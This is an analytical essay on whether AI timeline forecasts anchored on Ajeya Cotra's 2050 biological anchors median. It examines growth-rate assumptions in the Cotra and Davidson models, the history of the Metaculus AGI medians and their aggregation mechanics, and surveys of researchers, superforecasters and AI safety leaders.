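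Soon after the model came out, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI were about twelve and eight years earlier than Davidson's 2043. Some or all of the gap may be due to the additional two and a half years of AI progress they had seen, rather than to dropping the biological requirement. The new model also gave a later date for automated coding than the group's previous model, which hadn't used a biological requirement either.

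### How much the growth rate matters

In his 2026 retrospective, Alexander used John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model to explain why Cotra's date now looks about twenty years too late. Crox had compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's data on what happened after 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7.

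The measured figure combines 3.6 times more physical computation each year with algorithms that became 3.0 times as efficient. Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of computation. Their main mistake was to assume that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when they actually improved by about 200%. They also left out the increasing length of training runs, which made a smaller difference.

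A simple calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. If AGI needs 10³⁵, effective compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, and at a constant rate this takes

years = 12 / log₁₀(growth per year)

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Years needed | Year reached from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Crox's figure for Davidson's original settings | 30.2 | 2050 |
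| 3.6 times | Alexander's figure for Cotra and Davidson | 21.6 | 2041 |
| 8.3 times | the 3.6 rate with measured algorithmic progress | 13.1 | 2033 |
| 10.7 times | measured growth | 11.7 | 2031 |

Raising the overall rate from 3.6 to 10.7 brings the date forward by about ten years. Correcting only the algorithmic rate, from 1.3 to 3.0, brings it forward by eight and a half. A modeller who copied the low algorithmic rate would get a date in the 2040s even without knowing that Cotra's median was 2050. If several modellers used that rate, their dates would agree, and an outsider could mistake the agreement for anchoring on her median.

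The figure of 3.6 for the two models may be too high. Alexander gives the same number for the measured growth of physical computation alone, and Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply less. Under most of her hypotheses, her rates for spending, computation per dollar and algorithmic progress multiply to growth of 2.3 to 2.6 times a year, close to Crox's figure of 2.5 for Davidson. At 2.5, the simple calculation gives 2050, close to the date Cotra's model produced. The match is partly luck, since her model also caps spending and algorithmic progress. But a lower starting rate would make the growth assumption even more important than Alexander suggests.

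Alexander's account also fits Cotra better than it fits Davidson. Davidson calculated his own rate of software progress, so if it was too low, he did not simply copy the mistake. He also wrote that algorithmic efficiency was already doubling about once a year, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 30%.

Researchers still disagree about how fast algorithms improve. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecast that the computation needed to match an existing capability would fall 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% confidence interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates the gains from particular inventions and finds many of them small. It credits mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each input, with a two- or threefold gain in total, and five other common refinements with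 less than 1.5-fold combined.

Even if the true rate is only a doubling each year, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 7.2 a year. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude would then take 14 years, over seven years less than at a factor of 3.6 a year.

### What Crox changed

With its original settings, Davidson's model gave a date of about 2040 for AI able to automate the whole economy. Crox got 2030 by putting Epoch AI's growth rates into the model and lowering the amount of effective compute that AGI requires. The lower compute requirement had the larger effect, although Alexander attributes the 2030 date to the growth rates.

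| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Measured growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox's headline date of 2030 is later than the date in the last row because he also considered other scenarios. His central scenario gave 2027 or 2028, his aggressive one 2026, and his conservative one 2035.

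He worked out the lower requirement from what AI could already do. He estimated that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the work in AI research and development, and that the best of them had used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. Davidson had put six orders of magnitude between automating 1% of tasks and all of them. Starting at 2.5% leaves a little over five orders, so full automation would need about 2 × 10³² FLOP, compared with Davidson's setting of 10³⁶.

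This is close to the replacement test for an inherited input. Davidson's setting rested mostly on Cotra's distribution, and replacing it brought the date forward by about eight years. Some of that difference reflects new evidence rather than Davidson's reliance on Cotra, because Crox's estimate depends on AI systems that did not exist when Davidson published. The estimate also depends heavily on the 2.5% figure, which Crox could support only with indirect evidence. He thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable and called this the more debatable of his two changes.

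A higher compute requirement also delays the forecast more when effective compute grows slowly. Each extra order of magnitude in the requirement adds two and a half years if effective compute grows 2.5 times a year, but less than one year if it grows 10.7 times a year. Cotra's requirement therefore delayed forecasts most in later models that also assumed slow growth.

### Whether Cotra anchored on an earlier study

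Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" into algorithmic progress and spent less time on it than on any other main component of her model. The 16-month halving time for image recognition came from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six leading models until each was as accurate as AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The newest, from 2019, needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The only other systematic study Cotra knew of was from 2013, mostly before the boom in deep learning. She used another researcher's summary of it, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months.

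In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she says she used these halving times as "anchoring points" and adjusted them upward to get a range of two to three and a half years. One reason was that progress is easier when researchers target a narrow benchmark. She also thought that reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model might require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She said there was "massive room for judgment" and expected some readers to adjust the halving times downward instead.

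This looks like anchoring and adjustment, but Cotra's error is in the opposite direction from the one anchoring would produce. Epoch AI measured a rate of 3.0 times a year, which is a halving about every seven and a half months. If Cotra had stayed too close to the study's 16 months, her estimate should have fallen between those two figures. Instead, she chose a halving time longer than 16 months. Using 16 months unchanged would have made the date in the simple calculation about three and a half years earlier, so staying closer to the study would have improved her forecast.

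Hernandez and Brown's estimate still influenced the result. If they had found a halving time of seven and a half months and Cotra had lengthened it in the same proportion, she would have assumed about 11 to 20 months. But she had almost no other evidence, so it was reasonable to give their estimate a lot of weight. Alexander thinks the study was misleading because it measured an easy task. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task. Progress appears faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found.

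A commenter on the retrospective suspected that social pressure had more or less settled Cotra's conclusion in advance, and that if she had got algorithmic progress right, she would have changed other inputs until the date looked reasonable again. Alexander replied that she had only one suitable study, which left her little freedom to choose the rate. The commenter pointed out that her 2022 update shortened her timelines through about five other changes, so the model did have room for adjustment. That is true, but it doesn't show that she used that room in 2020 to reach a date she already had in mind. If she did, she was herding toward a date that other people would find reasonable.

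### Keeping or changing the defaults

In its review of timeline forecasts, Epoch AI asked its staff to rate how much they trusted five quantitative models, and Cotra's biological anchors report received half the total weight. A separate list of forecasts based on judgement included Cotra's 2040, which Epoch AI noted still came from the same model, and Karnofsky's 2060, for which her method was a major input. Those two had 29% of the second list's weight, so comparing the lists to see whether models and human judgement agreed partly meant comparing Cotra's model with itself.

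One critic of Open Philanthropy complained that funders were treating Cotra's weights on the biological anchors as a justified default. The critic considered the weights arbitrary and thought recent evidence should have changed them. The critic also guessed that most safety researchers would put the training requirement between 10²⁹ and 10³³ FLOP, and reported that Kokotajlo had set it at 3 × 10²⁹. Davidson's setting of 10³⁶ is about six and a half orders of magnitude above Kokotajlo's, a difference that would take about 16 years to cover at his original growth rate.

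A user who keeps a default value may agree with it, trust the person who chose it, or not have thought about it. The number in the spreadsheet is the same in each case, so the complaint about anchoring is hard to test. It would be more convincing if users had changed the default but stayed close to it without being able to explain why.

Defenders of a shared framework can reply that many people changed it. Kokotajlo used Cotra's spreadsheet to find that he disagreed with her most about the training requirement, and got a median near 2030. Others put forecasts from a tournament into her model. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* put Davidson's model online and let users change every main parameter, and Crox used it to move the predicted date by more than a decade.

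Critics also identified the report's weakest input, its forecast of algorithmic progress, fairly early. The blogger Nostalgebraist noted how much depended on this forecast, which Cotra had based on one paper about image classifiers. About two years after her report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also objected that she had entered important quantities as single values instead of distributions, which made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. If she had entered the rate of algorithmic progress as a wide distribution, people who reused it would have included her uncertainty in their own models.

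Changing the settings corrects only the mistakes that somebody has noticed. In *Open Thread 422*, a later post on his blog, Alexander shared a point that was new to him, from a reader named David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain by comparing other technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons had little to do with machine learning and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

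Cotra's model treats its estimate of the compute needed for AGI as the amount needed with 2020 algorithms, then lowers it for all later algorithmic progress. Someone who repeated the exercise in 2030 would get about the same requirement despite ten years of better algorithms, and so would forecast a later date for AGI. Davidson's model has the same problem because he used Cotra's distribution. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed it.

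## How the Metaculus AGI dates moved

About 20 people forecast on Metaculus's weakly general AI question in its first months. By mid-2026, roughly 1,800 people had forecast on it, and 1,900 on the general AI question. If these forecasters had anchored on Cotra's 2050, the community predictions should have drifted towards that year after September 2020 and then moved away from it slowly. The weakly general median came close to 2050 in 2021, but it had also been near 2050 before Cotra published anything, and it moved away quickly in 2022.

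### Two histories that are easy to mix up

| Date of snapshot | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open |
| August 2020 | 2032 | opened on 23 August |
| November 2020 | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | 2052 to mid-2057 |
| Spring 2022 | 2036 | – |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
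| December 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | – | July 2032 |
| End of October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Several of the early figures have circulated without the name of the question they belong to. *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a spring 2023 news article in The Decoder, reports that the median for the weakly general AI question had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, and the median for the general AI question from mid-2057 to October 2031.

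In spring 2022, people discussing Metaculus's "AGI" date said that it had just fallen to 2036, after a low of 2032 in August 2020 and a high of 2047 in October 2021. These figures almost certainly describe the weakly general question, so they don't contradict the mid-2057 date for the general question. The discussion concerned when AGI would be "publicly known", which was the wording of the weakly general question's original title. One participant warned that AI had almost solved the four required tasks already, which fits that question's exam and Atari game much better than the general question's requirement to assemble a model car. The date had also fallen by six years, from about 2042, which matches the earlier median that The Decoder reported for the weakly general question.

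Other evidence also puts the general median in the 2050s at that time. Alexander's figure of 2052 from early 2022 probably came from this question, since the weakly general median was about ten years earlier. A chart in the investment firm ARK Invest's annual research report, *Big Ideas 2024* (2024), shows general AI as 34 years away in May 2022, when Google demonstrated its LaMDA 2 chatbot. That implies a date of 2056.

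The same ARK Invest chart probably explains why *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, says that the Metaculus median for AGI was 50 years away as recently as 2020, although a caption in the review calls the figure a mean. Fifty years from 2020 is 2070, later than any median in the table. The chart shows a wait of 50 years when OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, but the general question did not open until August. According to a note under the chart, part of the line is an estimate for general AI derived from forecasts on a weaker benchmark, so the 50 years is probably ARK's conversion of the weakly general forecast. The chart's later values of 18 years at ChatGPT's launch and 8 years at GPT-4's do match the general question's medians of 2040 and 2031.

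Even the reported change over a single year depends on the starting snapshot. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours said that the general AI median had risen by two years over the previous year, to 2033. An earlier version of its review gave 2031, using figures from December 2024. By February 2025, the Metaculus median had dropped to April 2030, so the rise from that month was three years.

### Dates that forecasters read before answering

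Anyone who opened Metaculus's question on weakly general AI saw older forecasts before making their own. The question's background text, copied in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), cited two expert surveys. In the first, half of the AI researchers gave "high level machine intelligence" a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and a fifth put the 50% date at 2100 or later. In the second, the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 2040 to well past 2100. The text compared this range with the sliders that forecasters were about to use, and said it would be nice to narrow it considerably.

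The year 2040 therefore appeared twice, as the median of one survey and the 25th percentile of the other. A forecaster who relied on both would probably have chosen a median somewhat after 2040, and the early community prediction was 2050. That prediction can't have come from Cotra's draft, which she had not yet released. It may have come partly from the surveys, although a forecaster with no firm view would have been right to give them some weight.

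If the surveys influenced the Metaculus median, they did not keep it near their dates for long. By August 2020 the median had fallen to 2032, earlier than the middle range of the second survey. GPT-3 had come out in the meantime, and there were so few forecasters that a handful of new opinions could have moved the median a long way.

We can also put a limit on the surveys' later influence. Under the weighted-average formula, the median of January 2026 in spring 2023 could have included a weight on 2040 of at most

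(2026.0 − 2023.3) / (2040 − 2023.3) ≈ 0.16

and only if the forecasters' own evidence said that weakly general AI was about to arrive. Some individuals may still have given 2040 much more weight than this, because the calculation treats the whole group as a single forecaster.

### Whether Cotra's report pulled the medians towards 2050

The rise in 2021 is the best evidence on Metaculus for the influence of Cotra's report. She released her draft in September 2020, when the median for weakly general AI was about 2032, and by October 2021 the median was 2047. If forecasters had kept the yearly chance of its arrival constant, the passage of those 13 months would have moved the median only to about 2033. They instead acted as if the yearly chance had dropped from about 6% to under 3%.

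Even if the report caused the whole rise, it would count as anchoring only if forecasters moved further than Cotra's argument justified.

The timing fits the report only loosely. In November 2020, two months after Cotra's post, the median was still about 2032. Readers may have needed longer to read such a long draft, but an effect that begins months later is hard to separate from everything else that happened in 2021. Someone who accepted 2050 for TAI would normally expect weakly general AI well before then, so the report was not an obvious reason to put the weakly general AI date at 2047.

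The median for the general AI question went past 2050. It drifted later through 2021 and then fell steeply. Near its peak it stood at 2052, which matched the output of Cotra's model, and The Decoder reported that it reached mid-2057. A pull towards 2050 cannot by itself explain a median later than 2050. Forecasters could have started with Cotra's date and added several years for the robotics requirement, but then the match with 2052 that Alexander noticed was partly due to when he happened to look.

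In 2022 both Metaculus medians moved away from 2050 much faster than they would have under strong anchoring. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives medians of 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for general AI on 31 October 2022. By spring 2023 the weight on 2050 could have been at most about 0.1 for weakly general AI and 0.3 for general AI.

The general median of 2040 matched the date Cotra had moved to in August 2022, and it was still 2040 in November, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023). Some forecasters may have followed her. But the weakly general median had already dropped to 2036 by the spring, before her revision, and the general median fell by another nine years within about six months.

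### A missing successor to GPT-3

One forecaster suggested in spring 2022 that the median had risen during 2021 because OpenAI had not announced a successor to GPT-3. This could explain a surprisingly large move. Suppose that in August 2020 a forecaster gives equal odds to two possibilities. If GPT-3 is the start of a run of rapid progress, the median wait for weakly general AI is 6 years. If it is a one-off, the median wait is 35 years. Her overall median is the time t at which

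0.5 × 2^(−t/6) + 0.5 × 2^(−t/35) = 0.5

or about 13 years, which gives 2033.

She also puts the chance of a successor by October 2021 at 80% if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. When no successor appears, her odds on rapid progress fall from 1:1 to 1:4. The weights in the equation become 0.2 and 0.8, the median wait becomes about 25 years, and her date moves 13 years later, to 2046. She made this change by following Bayes' rule, without reading anyone else's forecast.

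These inputs are invented, and forecasters disagreed about whether 2021 was a disappointing year. One person who examined the plot thought that year's research had kept showing the benefits of scale, as believers in scaling expected. On that view, 2021 gave forecasters little reason to move their dates later. The explanation works best for people who had taken GPT-3 as a sign that much larger models would follow within months.

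### New papers or new forecasters

The fall in 2022 coincided with several impressive results, and people discussing it pointed to PaLM (Google's large language model), Chinchilla, Flamingo, DALL-E 2 and Gato. Gato was especially relevant because both Metaculus questions require one unified system, and it was a single DeepMind network that could play Atari games, chat and control a robot arm. DeepMind released it in May, so it could have contributed to the weakly general median's later fall to 2028 but not to the first drop to 2036.

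The median date on the general question seemed to start falling in December 2021, before any of these systems appeared. One possible cause is research on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering. But the data are too noisy to identify a particular month, and some medians recorded in early 2022 were for later dates than those recorded at the end of 2021. A sharp update in the first months of 2022 fits the data about as well as a steady decline from December.

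At the same time, in spring 2022, the number of forecasters on the question rose from 284 to 354 within a month, and about 60 of the new ones joined within a few days. Someone who followed the question wondered whether alarm on LessWrong and attention from Alexander's blog had drawn in people with shorter timelines. If so, the median could have fallen without any existing forecaster changing her mind.

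Newcomers alone could have moved the median from 2042 to 2036. Suppose all 70 of them chose dates before 2036 and none of the original 284 forecasters revised. For a simple median of the 354 forecasts to reach 2036, 177 have to fall before that year, so 107 of the original forecasts, or 38%, must already have done so. That is plausible for a group with a median of 2042 and wide disagreement.

Metaculus also gives recent forecasts much more weight. Metaculus keeps each person's latest forecast, ranks these from oldest to newest, and takes a weighted median. The weight of the forecast in position n is proportional to

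e^√n

With 354 forecasters, the newest 70 forecasts have about 87% of the total weight. If Metaculus used the same weights in 2022, 70 newcomers could have set the median almost by themselves. But existing forecasters who update their forecasts also count among the newest, so the same fall could have come from 70 newcomers or from 70 existing forecasters who updated after reading about PaLM.

The median has not always moved earlier as forecasters joined. Between Metaculus's December 2024 and February 2025 snapshots, 62 forecasters joined the general question and the median moved 21 months earlier. By the August 2025 snapshot, another 242 had joined and the median had moved 27 months later. In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier, which suggests that all these forecasters were responding to some of the same news. They may also have been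 reading one another's work.

The general question's median stopped its steep fall after spring 2023 and stayed between 2030 and 2033 in every later snapshot. A straight line through the question's history up to 2023 had the median moving 5.5 years earlier per year, so that the forecast date would match the current date on 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to forecasts from 2022 onwards fell by 16 years per year and put AGI at the end of October 2023. Someone looking only at the months of decline could have taken the repeated revisions in one direction as a sign of slow updating, but would have lost a bet that they would continue.

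When the median date held steady, it got closer each year, so forecasters were still raising the yearly chance of general AI. In spring 2023 the median was 8.5 years away, which corresponds to a constant yearly chance of about 8%. In Metaculus's mid-2026 snapshot it was a little over four years away, or about 15% a year. The median for the weakly general question moved about ten months later between December 2024 and the end of October 2025, so it stayed about as far away as before.

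### How the displayed median could become an anchor

Metaculus shows forecasters the community's forecast, which is newer and more prominent than any number in Cotra's report. When a user enters a forecast for a date, the page lists the community's median and quartiles beside her own, so she can see before submitting if her median is ten years from the community's.

Suppose the displayed median is 2042 and new research convinces each forecaster, judging alone, that 2030 is right. If each gives the displayed date a weight of 0.4 and their own date 0.6, the first wave of forecasts brings the median to about 2035. Forecasters in the second wave see 2035 and bring it to 2032, and a third wave brings it to 2031. The display delays the move to 2030 but doesn't prevent it, because the anchor moves with the forecasts. Nordhaus's test would detect the delay, because each revision is 0.4 times the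 one before. With a weight of 0.9 on the displayed date, the median would still be at about 2037 after five waves.

The median for weakly general AI fell from late 2042 to 2028 in well under a year, so any such delay was probably short in 2022. It could have lasted longer in quieter periods, when fewer people had a strong reason to disagree with the displayed date.

Old forecasts could also slow changes in the median. On Metaculus a forecast stands until its owner changes or withdraws it, and many people never return. Giving newer forecasts more weight reduces this problem on busy questions. With 1,900 forecasters, the newest tenth of forecasts have about 90% of the weight, and the oldest half together have a few millionths. But the weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age. If nobody forecast for a year, year-old forecasts would still determine the median.

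The scoring system gives forecasters a reason to copy the community prediction. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* acknowledges that a user could get decent scores by always matching that prediction, because it is on average much better than most forecasters. Metaculus formerly used a score that compared each person with the community, and found that most people's scores were negative. Someone who kept scoring below zero could improve by moving closer to the displayed median.

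Metaculus uses logarithmic scores, so a forecaster does best on average by giving the probabilities she really believes. If she knows less than the crowd, she ought to believe the crowd's forecast, so she can copy it without misreporting her beliefs. This copying still leaves the community prediction with less independent information than one would expect from the number of forecasters.

The scores are also a weak incentive on these questions. Metaculus averages scores over a question's whole scheduled life and counts the time after an early resolution as zero. The general AI question is scheduled to close in December 2199. If general AI arrived in November 2030, someone who had forecast since the first day would be scored on about 10 of 179 years, and would get less than 6% of the score they would get if only those 10 years counted. A user who copies the AGI median is more likely to be doing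 it to save time, or because they trust other people, than to earn points.

### Hidden periods and expiring forecasts

Metaculus has tried to limit these effects by hiding the community prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts do not "ground" later ones. Many tournament questions have longer hidden periods, and in some, forecasts made during that time count for half or even all of a person's coverage of the question. This encourages people to forecast before they can see anyone else's view.

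Metaculus seems to have hidden the community prediction on the AGI questions for only about two days. It normally calculates a "spot score" from each user's forecast at the moment it reveals the community prediction. It lists the spot score date as 20 January 2020 for the weakly general question and 25 August 2020 for the general question, each two days after the question opened. Almost everyone who has forecast on either question could therefore have seen the median first.

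Users can hide the community prediction in their settings. Metaculus staff have also considered a leaderboard that counts only each person's last forecast before the median became visible, and accuracy measures that exclude forecasts close to the community's. Either would reward people for knowing something the crowd did not.

Other changes deal with old forecasts. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* introduced a button for confirming an unchanged forecast, which separates people who still believe 2040 from people who have forgotten they entered it. In early 2025 Metaculus told users that they could withdraw forecasts they did not want to keep updating. It also began withdrawing forecasts automatically, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. That works well for a question lasting a year, but on the general AI question 10% is about 18 years, so a forecast from August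 2020 would last until 2038, later than the current median for the event.

### What individual records could settle

Metaculus has the data needed to separate some of these explanations. When it reviewed its AI record, it counted 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 users on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, and 13,683 forecasts by 1,114 users on 88 questions about numbers or dates. Users in the second group averaged about 12 forecasts each across all 88 questions, which is too few to test most individuals for slow updating but enough to test many of them together.

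A researcher could test whether new forecasters caused the median to drop in 2022 by recalculating it using only the 284 people who had forecast before the newcomers arrived. If the recalculated median stayed near 2042, the newcomers caused the drop, but if it also fell to 2036, existing forecasters had changed their minds. Their full probability distributions would also show how likely they thought AGI was by fixed dates.

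Explaining the rise in 2021 requires comparing the forecasts that the same people made before and after 18 September 2020. If the report pulled forecasters towards 2050, those who had given 2030 should have moved later, and those who had given 2080 should have moved earlier. If the cause was the lack of a successor to GPT-3, most people would have moved later, including some who were already beyond 2050. Either pattern could have raised the median from 2032 to 2047, so the median alone is not enough to tell them apart.

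To measure the influence of the displayed median, a researcher could compare forecasts made in the last hours before it is revealed with those made in the first hours after. Forecasters in both groups would have nearly the same news, so a sudden clustering around the community's date would probably come from the display. The AGI questions had so few early forecasters that the researcher would need to pool them with many other AI questions. Comparing users who choose to hide the median with those who don't would be less convincing, because people who hide it may already be more independent. Randomly hiding it from some users, as the Estimize experiment did with earnings forecasts, would solve that problem.

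Forecast records do not show who had read Cotra's biological anchors report. The two questions have more than 1,300 comments in total, and some users may have cited the report there to explain a change in their forecast. But users who took 2050 from a friend or a blog post without saying so would look the same in the data as those who worked out the date themselves.

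## Forecasts from groups with different exposure to the report

If later forecasters anchored on Cotra's median of 2050, people who knew her report should give dates closer to 2050 than people who didn't. This comparison measures anchoring only if both groups would have given the same dates without the report. Nobody has assigned the report at random, and many of the people who sought it out already worried about AI. The surveyed groups also answered in different years, about different events. These differences would hide a small anchoring effect, but a large one might still be visible.

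### Machine learning researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys people who have published at leading AI venues. Its main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will be feasible, whether or not employers adopt it. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Cotra considered HLMI a harder target than TAI, because machines that merely complement human workers could be transformative. Someone who shared her view of AI progress should therefore expect HLMI somewhat later than 2050.

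Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the 50% date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in summer 2022 and 2047 in October 2023. These are the years in which the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%. The 2062 date that Alexander quoted also comes from the 2016 survey.

Most of these researchers had probably never used Cotra's report. In 2023 AI Impacts asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", which AI Impacts explained on the form as having a particular interest in the topic, according to its *FAQ*. Most people who had worked through a draft of more than 200 pages on the subject would presumably have chosen that answer. AI Impacts didn't ask about the report, and some of the other researchers may have heard its forecast date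 second-hand.

Yet the group's median date for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060 in six years, with Cotra's report coming out in between. It was about ten years later than her median of 2050 both before and after the report. Its stability is therefore no proof of anchoring on her date, though someone who didn't know who the respondents were could easily mistake it for that. Respondents had also come to see HLMI as slightly more likely in any given year. With a constant yearly chance, six years without HLMI would have moved the date to 2067. To keep it at 2060, they had to raise the yearly chance from about 1.5% to 1.8%.

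The drop to 2047 raised the yearly chance to about 2.8%. AI Impacts links to its past surveys in its invitations, so some respondents could have looked up the previous date before answering. If any did, it had little effect on their answers. The obvious explanation for the drop is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the two surveys. AI Impacts also invited authors from six venues in 2023, up from two, but researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers.

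Respondents don't seem to have had a firm date in mind. Between 2022 and 2023, their dates for 32 narrower tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of those dates moved later. The wording of the question had a larger effect than the year's news. As in 2016, respondents asked for probabilities implied later dates than those asked for years. In 2023, the first group's answers put HLMI 34 years away, while the second group's put it 17 years away. Another group was asked when every occupation would be fully automated, which sounds like much the same achievement, and their answers gave a date of 2116.

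The forecast also depends on how analysts combine the answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) pooled the questions about tasks and occupations and got a 20% chance by 2048, a year after the headline median for HLMI, and an 80% chance by 2103.

The 2023 result is therefore weak evidence of anchoring, even though it is only three years from Cotra's median of 2050. If anything, it counts against strong anchoring, because several people who knew her report well gave medians further from 2050. Davidson's median in 2023 was 2043, Lifland's in January 2024 was 2038, and Kokotajlo's was 2027. Their definitions were less demanding than HLMI, which explains part of the difference.

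The dates have apparently continued to move earlier. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and summed up the results as "sooner than we thought" in the subtitle of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022. It recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions. Participants argued in teams and wrote down their reasons. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

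One question was when a single AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test and *Montezuma's Revenge*. This is harder than the Metaculus question on weakly general AI and easier than the one on general AI. The superforecasters' median was 2060, and the nine AI experts' median was 2046. Metaculus users' forecasts that day were 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for general AI, so the superforecasters' date was twenty years later than the Metaculus date for general AI, a harder event.

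*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists the optimistic bias of Metaculus users on AI and the failed predictions of Kurzweil and others among the teams' written arguments for later dates. The XPT forecasters therefore knew of a prominent number and deliberately avoided it, though it may still have led some of them to forecast dates a few years earlier than they otherwise would have.

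Participants also forecast several inputs to Cotra's model, and expected far smaller training budgets than she did. The Forecasting Research Institute later ran the model with the superforecasters' median answers but kept her distribution of compute requirements. The chance that the necessary training run would be affordable by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%, and the median date moved to about 2080. The whole thirty-year delay therefore came from the superforecasters' lower expectations for the supply of computation.

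So people can spend months on the questions in Cotra's framework without adopting her assumptions or her date. However, nobody recorded which of the superforecasters had read the report, and they could forecast a training budget without knowing that her model's output was 2050. Spending and the price of computation have since followed a path close to Cotra's, so the superforecasters would have forecast this input more accurately if they had stayed closer to her figures.

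The 2080 date combines the superforecasters' budgets with Cotra's requirement, so it is also not their own forecast. With their inputs, her model gives about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070. When the institute asked them directly after the tournament, they gave 3.8%, with TAI defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. They gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, under yet another definition. Like the machine learning researchers, they gave very different answers to questions that sound alike.

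The AI experts' answers look more like anchoring. Specialists who join a tournament about existential risk are more likely than superforecasters to know Cotra's work, and their median was only four years from hers. Five of them also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. Their median was 46%, the same as the probability of TAI by that year in Cotra's model, but a median of five forecasts is just one person's answer. The standard deviation of the AI experts' dates for the four-test system also rose by 35% during the tournament, whereas a common pull towards 2050 would tend to keep their dates together.

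The standard deviation of the superforecasters' answers fell by 38%. Herding could have contributed, because the tournament's scoring of long-range questions rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers. That would have drawn the group towards its own centre of 2060, ten years later than Cotra's date.

### AI safety leaders and the newest panels

AI safety leaders probably know Cotra's report better than any other group in these surveys. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend an invitation-only meeting on existential risk gave their median dates for AGI, which the organisers defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median answer of 2033. Half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045, so none was as late as 2050.

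The limit used earlier for individual forecasters applies here as well. If the group's own evidence had said that AGI was about to arrive, a median of 2033 could have included a weight on 2050 of at most

(2033 − 2026) / (2050 − 2026) ≈ 0.29

The true weight is probably much smaller, since few of them can have thought AGI was only weeks away. For the respondent who gave 2045, the limit is 0.79, so the survey provides almost no evidence about whether that person anchored.

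The group's early median is less informative than it looks because of how its members were selected. People who think AGI is far off have less reason to work on AI safety, and those who work on it anyway are less likely to become leaders in the field. One reader of the survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, then told them to read memos by some of the most central proponents of those ideas. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos, but agreed that an event about existential risk attracts people with a certain outlook.

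Selection of this kind could also hide anchoring. Suppose the leaders would have forecast 2029 without Cotra's report, but gave its 2050 median a weight of 0.2. Their median would be 0.2 × 2050 + 0.8 × 2029, or about 2033. An outsider would see that the group forecast much earlier dates than other experts did and conclude that 2050 had not influenced it.

Another reader compared the spread of the leaders' answers with that in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The middle half of the leaders' dates covers five years, while the middle half of the survey's dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The leaders' range is narrower partly because the bar was lower, at 90% of roles, and partly because of who was invited to the meeting. Herding may also have narrowed it, but if so, the leaders herded around the early 2030s.

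Another comparison uses more closely matched definitions. Epoch AI described a group of forecasters who had predicted AI progress in 2025 and whose views are fairly common in the AI safety community. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, under almost the same definition that AI Impacts uses. The machine learning researchers had said 2047 in late 2023. The Epoch AI group, which is closer to Cotra's intellectual circle, gave a date about 17 years earlier than the researchers' and 20 years earlier than her 2050. Most of the group had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Some may be too new to the field to have read a 2020 report, but they would have met plenty of people who had.

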